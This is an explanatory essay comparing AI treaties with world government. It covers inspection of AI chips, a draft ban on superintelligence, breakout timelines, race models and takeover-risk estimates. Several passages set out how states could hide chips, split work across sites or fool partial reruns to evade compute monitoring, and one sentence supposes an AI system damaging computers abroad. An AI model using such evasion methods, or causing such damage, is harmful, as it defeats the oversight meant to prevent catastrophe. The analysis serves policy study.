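The most revealing check would use the chips themselves, which could keep a protected record of their work. Inspectors could analyse this record without seeing the owner's code or data. Some chips already have security features of this kind. But a government with physical access to a chip might break the protection, and an untrustworthy manufacturer might build in a backdoor. States might have to replace many existing chips before they could rely on this method.

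Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips to check whether the traffic matches the owner's declared work. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips. No one yet knows how to prove from the traffic alone that the chips did nothing else.

Power meters and other sensors give a rougher check. Inspectors would use a site's electricity use to estimate how much computing it had done, then rerun samples of the declared work on a computer both sides trust. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the estimated total, the owner would have to explain the rest. A cheater might write code that looks innocent when inspectors rerun only part of it. The two sides would also have to build the trusted computers, which is hard when each suspects the other of tampering.

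The remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews and spying. An employee might report hidden chips or a faked test, two engineers might give conflicting accounts of the same project, and an intelligence agency might intercept the engineers' messages. Governments have long used all three methods and could start applying them to AI almost at once. But whistleblower programmes fail if the few people who know the secret are loyal or afraid to speak, and interviews fail if those people lie well. Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's permission, but a government that accuses a rival on secret evidence may struggle to convince others.

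Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected cheaters to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers had done much more work on these devices. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure chips were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought two to five more years was a reasonable estimate.

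Several imperfect checks can together catch most violations. If each of the six checks had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would miss it 12.5% of the time, and all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three human checks at once, so until the technical checks are ready, the chance of missing a violation may be well above 12.5%.

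### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want states to stop developing more capable general AI until they know how to do it safely, which might take decades. They published the full text of a possible agreement in November 2025. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think one violation anywhere could kill everyone, so their terms are much stricter than someone less worried might choose.

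Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later add members. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would organise inspections and could change the limits in an emergency, though a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan's position is awkward because it makes most of the chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

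The main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training run above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Owning linked chips with more power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

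Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit on training is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

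Countries would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips to declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them continuously. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

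The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. They would ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across unmonitored sites, and work on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This may be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Monitoring the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be much harder. A few researchers with an unusual idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

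Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb their data centres. Scher and colleagues think the agreement must restrict non-members because they would otherwise catch up. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would reach the same point in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might do so in a couple of years.

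### How many chips could a cheater hide?

Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. Monitors don't have to find every chip to achieve this, as long as the cheater has less than 1% of the computing power it would otherwise have used.

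The table below shows how long different numbers of hidden H100s would need to complete two training runs, at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for training on 16 of them. The larger run, of 10^27 operations, is the size at which members of Forethought's proposed international project would need permission. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard it would be to find that many chips in one place.

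| Hidden chips | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Probably difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |

A site big enough to finish a very large training run quickly would be hard to hide. A cheater could break the 10^24 limit with far fewer chips, but Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods.

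The cheater could also divide its chips among many sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the larger run in about three years if they worked together efficiently, and inspectors might find none of them. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips from the factory is safer than searching for secret buildings. Tracking works better for new chips than for the millions already sold, which nobody tracked centrally.

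Research could undo much of this protection. If the number of operations needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds each year, a hundredfold delay would disappear in a little over four years. The cheater could wait, then use the same hidden chips to train an equally capable model in three months. The ban on research therefore matters as much as the count of chips, and it is much harder to verify.

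### Enforcing it against a great power

The draft would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council needs a consensus to order a challenge inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Either could also stop the council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto from the control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused.

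The United States and China would also each run their own intelligence effort. A member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council, which would review them afterwards. Other members would promise not to treat a justified action as aggression. In practice, China would have to decide whether to attack a data centre in the United States, or the United States one in China, and trust the other side not to retaliate. Hamilton's complaint that a league can enforce its rules only by war applies especially strongly here.

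Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium plant and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for enforcement. These cases make enforcement against a small state look credible. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so the cases are weak evidence that anyone would bomb a nuclear power.

Some strategists would rely on sabotage instead of a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project first. This could discourage an open attempt, but the rivals would have to know where the project was and damage it badly enough to matter. A state that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its chips and spread them out. An agreement with inspectors could make such threats less dangerous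 by letting a state prove that it isn't cheating.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that neither the diplomacy nor the technical tools are ready for limits on military AI, and want AI researchers to work with arms control specialists on both. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is mostly software, and it changes during the years negotiations usually take. In the meantime, Fujimoto and Benz see a role for confidence-building measures, through which states share information without accepting limits. This aim is much more modest than Scher and colleagues', but it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other first.

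### How a race becomes dangerous

The value of an agreement also depends on how dangerous the race would be without one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful technology. Each state i has some research ability, x_i, and chooses how much care to take, s_i, between 0 and 1. Care slows it down, so its performance is k_i = x_i − s_i. Its chance of beating state j is

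P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s_i and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. The number η measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing to its rival.

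States take more risks as the race becomes more decisive, because a small cut in care is then more likely to win it. They also take more risks when enmity is high. If the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, both states become less careful, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to win, but two states that learn they are nearly tied may both cut corners on safety. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race was safer when each side knew the other's ability if the parameter m was below about 6, and more dangerous if m was higher.

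In a race where both competitors' abilities are known and the better performer always wins, the leader's level of care is the gap between the two abilities divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.09 means the leader's care is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A gap of 0.45 lowers that chance to 50%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted about its strength but kept the facts secret. The Americans believed they were behind and built quickly, then discovered in 1961 that they had about 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases fit the model and show governments hurrying, but they don't measure how much the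 hurry raised the risk of an accident.

AI inspections would show the United States and China how close they are. This does little harm while the agreement holds, but the model suggests that if it collapsed and the race was very decisive, the knowledge could make both sides less careful than they would have been without it. An inspectorate could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each country was complying. Scher and colleagues' draft instead gives the two powers everything the technical body learns, because neither would trust a summary.

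An agreement could also lower enmity by promising the loser a share of the benefits. With the gap still at 0.09, reducing enmity (η) from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut the chance of disaster from 90% to 10%. However, states would have to believe the promise, and nobody could force a winner with a decisive advantage to keep it.

### Breakout in months

A state that can move fast enough could break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors from a legal data centre and starting to train. According to the table above, a run of 10^27 operations would take about four months on 100,000 H100s, or about 12 days on a million if they could all work together. In 1946, by contrast, Oppenheimer and the other American consultants expected that a government that seized a nuclear plant would need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war.

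The draft requires a country that wants to leave to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips before leaving. This helps only if the country follows the procedure. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, although they admit that breakout time may be too short while the chips exist. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of using AI.

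Other measures could lengthen breakout time without destroying anything. Each power could have a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips, or both could keep their chips in third countries, which could seize them if either power left the agreement. Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The data centre could still run models to answer users' questions, but it could not train a large one. A violator would first have to rewire the building, which might give other states time to act.

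AI progress has meanwhile been very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. An analysis of its data from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

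Growing tenfold a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. The analysis expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, but even threefold growth a year is fast compared with diplomacy. Negotiators took nine years to agree on the START treaty of 1991, and AI could go from harmless to very dangerous during talks that long.

Faster progress may also let a cheater begin a breakout without training a new model. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by being run. METR has since reported that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A cheater might now do forbidden research by running thousands of copies of a legal model, which would look much like ordinary use from outside, and train a new model only at the end.

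METR's tasks leave out much of what a research team does, so its results don't prove that existing models could carry out such a project alone. Still, they make the draft's main assumption less safe than in 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring what models are doing is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one, and that it may become impossible if governments wait too long.

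### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but as of December 2026 they had not agreed to limit it. Their presidents held a two-day summit in Washington in September that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

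Stan (2026) wrote in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. But the Chinese government's announcement still called it AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The difference could cause confusion in a future treaty, because Scher and colleagues use almost the same word for a much narrower and more dangerous kind of system.

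On 12 November the United States and China were still developing the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to share methods for testing advanced models. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an AI system from one country damaged computers in the other and the damage looked like a deliberate attack. But a government that was secretly breaking an agreement would be unlikely to report the violation through the channel.

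In 2024 the US and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues suggest building on that understanding. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control, but that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

Promises of human control are vague. A person who approves a target chosen by a computer is involved in the decision, but may have only seconds to check the target. An inspector would find it very hard to tell afterwards how much control that person had.

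The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. It doesn't bind China, and other states haven't agreed to penalize companies that break their commitments.

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations, communication channels and information sharing. The current talks resemble parts of those early stages, but the two governments have not announced any of the limits, inspections or penalties that a strong treaty would need.

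### What one government would add

A world government's clearest advantage for AI would be ending rivalry between states. Baker and colleagues describe how American and Chinese officials both backed away from stricter AI rules because each country feared falling behind the other. A world government would have no foreign rival, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is like reducing η to zero, so that nobody gains by cutting corners.

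Under a world government, companies might still race one another for money, and regions or army commanders might race for power. A world government could order them to stop, but the American and Chinese governments can already give such orders to their own companies. They hold back partly because each fears the other country. An agreement could remove that fear, as unification would, if both sides trusted the inspections. The extra benefit of unification therefore depends on how often that trust would fail.

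A world government could also compel inspections. No member could veto a search, and the police could enter a suspicious building without using up one of 20 visits a year. If a company refused to shut down its chips, a court could order the electricity supplier to cut off the power. A treaty can provide for similar searches, but it can't force a great power's soldiers to let inspectors in. This advantage would be greatest in an open breakout, when other states might have only weeks to respond. But, as with nuclear weapons, the world government would have this advantage only if it controlled the armed forces in the area.

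A world government would have much the same trouble as national governments in finding small groups of hidden chips. Scher and colleagues expect national authorities to struggle to find fewer than about 100 chips even in their own countries, where they can demand sales records and send in the police. A world government would have the same tools. It would do better against secret projects that a national government now protects, since that government would no longer control the search. Local officials might still protect a project, but they would have more trouble than a national government in supplying it with thousands of chips and a power station.

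A single inspectorate would also remove the safeguard of having inspectors from different governments check each other's work. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10^22 operations, and each has reason to look for what the other missed. Inspectors who all answer to one government might share its mistakes or its wish for a powerful new system. The government could set up competing inspectorates, but it would appoint the people who run them.

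A world government that wanted to build superintelligence would still have to align it, that is, make it reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a state can remove all risk by taking enough care. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to do this for superintelligence, so slower work by a single government might not be enough. That government could wait for better methods more easily than states in a race could. But if its leaders became impatient or wrongly thought they had solved the problem, no other state would be left to stop them.

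A world government may also come too late to help with advanced AI. Wendt expects a world state to take 100 to 200 years, while Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. A treaty would also be hard to finish by then, but the United States and China could agree on inspections without first merging their governments and armies.

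## Estimating how much safety depends on unification

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much safety unification would add to a strong treaty regime. Forecasters have estimated the risk of nuclear war and of an AI takeover, and how much cooperation might reduce each. Their figures put rough limits on what a world government could add. A more exact estimate has to use invented numbers, but it can still show which assumptions matter.

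### What existing forecasts imply

The largest survey of nuclear experts is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), by Williams, Karger and colleagues. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5%, or about 0.25% a year. The median superforecaster put it at 1%, or about 0.05% a year.

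The survey also covered six policies, including a secure crisis line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews to prevent accidental launches. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. If the experts are right, even a world government that ended nuclear risk completely could remove only twice as much risk as the six policies, so a treaty regime that included all six would capture at least half of the gain from unification.

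The minimum is less reliable than it looks. A government can adopt some of the policies alone, such as ending the American president's power to order a launch without anyone else's approval. Two of the six are treaties, the ban on nuclear tests and a proposed ban on making more bomb material, and the median expert thought they would reduce the risk by only 10% and 9%. The experts also judged the policies as if they were already in force, so their estimates are little evidence of how often states would abandon the policies.

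For AI, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a 7% risk of takeover if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort to prevent it. If these were the risks under treaties and under today's order, a world government could remove at most the last seven percentage points, and treaties would capture at least 91% of the gain. But today's developers do make some effort, so the current risk may be lower. If it were 40%, the treaties' minimum share would fall to 83%. Both figures assume that the cooperation lasts. The risk estimates are best guesses, since there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

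Estimates of the dangers of a world government are just as rough. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In the book chapter the figure comes from, he raised it to 25% if the number of countries fell to one.

### A worked example

Suppose a treaty regime and a world government each alternate between working and broken down. The treaty breaks down when a great power leaves it or openly ignores it, and the government breaks down when it splits into rival states. In either case, the world faces the full risk of having no coordination until the treaty or government is working again.

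In the long run, breakdowns and repairs must happen equally often, which gives

share of time broken down = failure rate / (failure rate + repair rate)

As long as the annual risks are small, the average risk is close to

(share of time working × risk when working) + (share of time broken down × risk without coordination)

Every number from here on is invented unless it comes with a source. Let the annual risk of catastrophe be 0.30% without coordination and 0.05% under a working treaty. The treaty has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, and once it has lapsed, states have a 10% chance each year of restoring it. It is therefore out of action for 2/12, or one-sixth, of the time, and the average risk is

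(5/6 × 0.05%) + (1/6 × 0.30%) = 0.092%

If a world government never breaks up and has an annual risk of 0.03%, the captured share is (0.30 − 0.092) / (0.30 − 0.03), or 77%. The marginal gain is about 0.06 percentage points a year, or nearly six points over a century.

Real governments break up. Suppose this one has a 0.5% chance of breaking up each year and, once broken up, a 2% chance of reuniting each year. It lasts 200 years on average, four times as long as the treaty, but takes 50 years to reunite, while states restore the treaty in ten. The government is therefore broken up a fifth of the time. Its average risk rises to 0.084%, the captured share rises to 96%, and the marginal gain falls to less than 0.01 percentage points a year.

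A little algebra shows where these shares come from. The captured share is the product of two ratios:

(time the treaty works / time the government works) × (risk a working treaty removes / risk a working government removes)

With the unbreakable government, the first ratio is 0.83 and the second is 0.25/0.27, or 0.93. Most of the safety the treaty fails to capture is lost while it is out of action. The breakable government works only 80% of the time, so the first ratio rises to 1.04. In this example, a longer life or a quicker recovery would help the treaty more than better inspectors would.

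### When the share and the gain disagree

If the risk without coordination is 1% a year instead of 0.30%, and everything else stays the same, the treaty's average risk rises to 0.208% a year. The treaty then captures 82% of the risk reduction that the unbreakable government would provide, up from 77%, so it looks slightly more adequate. But unification also looks three times as valuable, because its marginal gain over the treaty rises from about 0.06 to 0.18 percentage points a year.

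Both figures are right. When the world is more dangerous, a working treaty removes more risk, but each lapse does more harm. The treaty works only five-sixths of the time, so the share can never exceed 83% here, however high the risk goes, while the gain has no such limit. If a catastrophe killed 10 million people, the gain would save an average of about 6,000 lives a year in the first case and 18,000 in the second.

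Dividing every risk in the original example by six would make the risk without coordination match the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% for nuclear war. The captured share would stay at 77%, but the marginal gain would fall to about 0.01 percentage points a year. People disagree even more about extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses annual extinction risks of 0.00016% from superforecasters and 0.00385% from specialists, a 24-fold difference. Two people whose estimates differ that much could agree on the captured share and still disagree about whether unification is worthwhile.

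So anyone who makes this comparison should give both numbers. A supporter of world government has to weigh the gain in safety against the dangers of creating one and of tyranny.

### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The gains are in percentage points a year.

| Assumption | Treaty's average annual risk | Share and gain against an unbreakable government | Share and gain against a government that can break up |
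|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.092% | 77%, 0.062 | 96%, 0.008 |
| A working treaty leaves a risk of 0.10%, not 0.05% | 0.133% | 62%, 0.103 | 77%, 0.049 |
| The treaty lapses at 6.3% a year, not 2% | 0.147% | 57%, 0.117 | 71%, 0.063 |
| States restore the treaty at 2% a year, not 10% | 0.175% | 46%, 0.145 | 58%, 0.091 |
| Risk without coordination is 1%, not 0.30% | 0.208% | 82%, 0.178 | 102%, −0.016 |

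In the last row, the risk without coordination is high enough to make the government that can break up more dangerous than the treaty, because it spends slightly more time broken down. With these numbers, the two are equally safe when that risk is 0.53% a year. Someone who thinks the risk is higher should prefer whichever order spends less time broken down, even if the other is safer while it works.

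The annual lapse rate of 6.3% comes from AI 2040, a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the United States and China to slow AI development together. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the group's own analysis gives a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a lapse rate of 2% a year, the chance would be 18%.

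States can influence the lapse rate through a treaty's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips with built-in limits, models two powers that could abandon an agreement and race. In this model, the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. Existing treaties largely let each member decide whether to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the exit terms of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that they mainly cover how a single state may leave. None of the treaties states the conditions under which the whole treaty would end.

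The weakest assumption in the example is that breakdowns happen at random. Hamilton, Einstein and Russell all expected agreements to fail when they were most needed. Suppose that the risk without coordination is 0.2% in nine years out of ten and 1.2% in the tenth, a crisis year, so the average is still 0.30%. Suppose also that the treaty still works five-sixths of the time but is always broken down in crisis years. The average risk under the treaty then nearly doubles, from 0.092% to 0.175%, and the share of the unbreakable government's risk reduction that the treaty captures drops from 77% to 46%.

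A world government might also break up in a crisis. If the breakable government is also always broken up during the crisis years, its average risk is 0.164% and the captured share is 92%. The argument that treaties fail in a crisis therefore strengthens the case for unification only if a world government would hold together better than they do. That is plausible if the crisis is a rearmament race between states, but much less plausible if it is a struggle for control of the government itself.

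### How long unification would take to pay off

The danger of the transition to a world government can be treated as a one-off cost. The break-even time is

extra transition risk / marginal gain a year

The top line should include only the transition risk beyond that of setting up a strong treaty regime. The unbreakable government in the original example makes up for an extra risk of 2% in about 32 years and an extra risk of 10% in 162 years. With the extra risk at 2%, the time falls to 11 years if the uncoordinated risk is 1% a year, and rises to about 195 years if every annual risk is a sixth as large as in the original example.

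For the government that can break up, the formula gives a break-even time of about 260 years. This is too pessimistic because the average risk of 0.084% includes long periods of disunity, and a new world government would start out united. If both it and the treaty begin in working order, the marginal gain over the first century averages about 0.024 percentage points a year, three times the long-run figure, and the break-even time falls to about 70 years. That may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a new government is no more likely to break up than an old one. Fearon and Laitin found that states were more likely to have a civil war in their first two years of independence.

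A world government that takes more than a century to break even will do so only if the danger lasts that long. If better defences made pathogens or missiles much less dangerous in fifty years, a world government that needed seventy to break even would have been a mistake. The calculation also leaves out the risk of tyranny. Someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as a catastrophe, and thinks unification would add a 5% chance of it, would have to wait more than 110 years for the unbreakable government to break even, instead of 32.

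### Four kinds of danger

A single average hides large differences between dangers. Some come mainly from rivalry, which unification might end, while others would trouble any government.

| Danger | What a strong treaty would leave unsolved | What unification would leave unsolved | The assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Great powers could leave and rearm, or use any weapons the treaty let them keep | Civil war, perhaps over the government's own arsenal, and the knowledge of how to build bombs | Whether a world government would be broken down for less of the time than a treaty |
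| State biological weapons | Secret programmes that a government's own soldiers protect | Small hidden laboratories, and secret work by officials or rebels | Whether inspectors could enter military sites |
| Advanced AI | Hidden chips, better training methods, and a great power that breaks out within months | Hidden chips, AI that nobody knows how to align, and misuse by the government itself | Whether a violator could win before the others responded |
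| Climate change | States that leave the cost of cutting emissions to others | Warming from past emissions, and disputes between regions over who pays | Whether payments could keep the large emitters in |

For biological weapons, the two orders differ mostly in how much access their inspectors or police have. Suppose treaty inspectors have a 10% chance each year of exposing a secret state programme, and a world government's police have a 30% chance. The programme then has a 17% chance of staying hidden for 17 years under the treaty and a 0.2% chance under the world government. But if the laboratory is small and private, the host government also wants to find it, and the yearly chance of exposure may be almost the same under both orders.

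An annual average is a poor measure of the risk from AI, because most of the danger may fall within a few years. If an agreement has to hold for ten years without a break, an annual lapse rate of 2% gives it an 82% chance of doing so, and a rate of 6.3% gives it a 52% chance. The repair rate hardly matters if a violator can win before the others restore the agreement. A world government might not find the last hidden chips either. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, partly through the manufacturers' sales records. If there were ten million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000.

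Economists disagree about how much AI rivals need a common authority. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

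Suppose the profits of two equally matched firms grow by 10% a year when both race, and by 6% when both keep pace with safety research. Racing adds four percentage points to growth, so the firms are better off pacing together if racing would bring a constant disaster risk of more than 4% a year. Even then, each might be tempted to race while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves without a government when it is high enough. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. An agreement might settle those expectations, in which case a common authority would add little. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, which is a reason for inspections.

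Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model the race has already started, the rival will not wait, and the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so its size does not affect when either side chooses to deploy. Both deploy earlier than a planner who counted the harm to everyone would, and the resulting loss grows with the severity of a catastrophe. On these assumptions the marginal gain from unification could be large. But Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the incentive to deploy when the expected result is harmful. A treaty could promise that share, though someone would have to make the winner deliver it.

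The two models differ mainly on whether a state that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the answer depends on how much states fear a catastrophe and how far one leads the other. Both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going. A verified treaty should help most in a fourth case, where both would like to pause but need to trust each other first.

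Climate change is the only danger for which researchers have calculated something close to a captured share. In *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, Lessmann and colleagues compared five economic models of climate agreements and scored each coalition from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (full cooperation by every region). A world government might not achieve full cooperation, so a coalition's share of what such a government could achieve would probably be higher than its score.

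Without payments between members, coalitions that nobody wanted to leave or join achieved less than 10% of the possible gain in welfare in three of the five models, and a fourth model had no such coalition. In the fifth, such a coalition achieved 77%, but only because the model combined much of the world into a region that acted as one, which in effect assumed a good deal of unification before the negotiations began. Without that region, the best coalition achieved 21%.

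Payments helped a great deal. When members could compensate those that would otherwise leave, the best stable coalitions achieved 11%, 38%, 47%, 68% and 100% of the gain in the five models. This is encouraging for treaties, although the results vary widely between models. But *The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, a study for the OECD, used a version of one of the same models and found that no coalition large enough to matter was stable, even with payments.

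The payments also have to go to the right countries. Lessmann and colleagues tested several familiar rules for sharing the burden, such as equal emission rights per person, and found that they nearly always made coalitions less stable. A treaty may therefore have to pay the countries most likely to leave, whether or not they deserve it. A world government could share the cost more fairly, since its regions could not simply leave.

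The captured share would also change as the planet warmed. In the model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), India leaves the coalition around 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and there is a risk of an abrupt and damaging change in the climate. That change occurs in 2060, and another group of Asian countries then leaves. After 2075 the gap between the stable coalition and full cooperation widens, so cooperation becomes both more valuable and harder to maintain.
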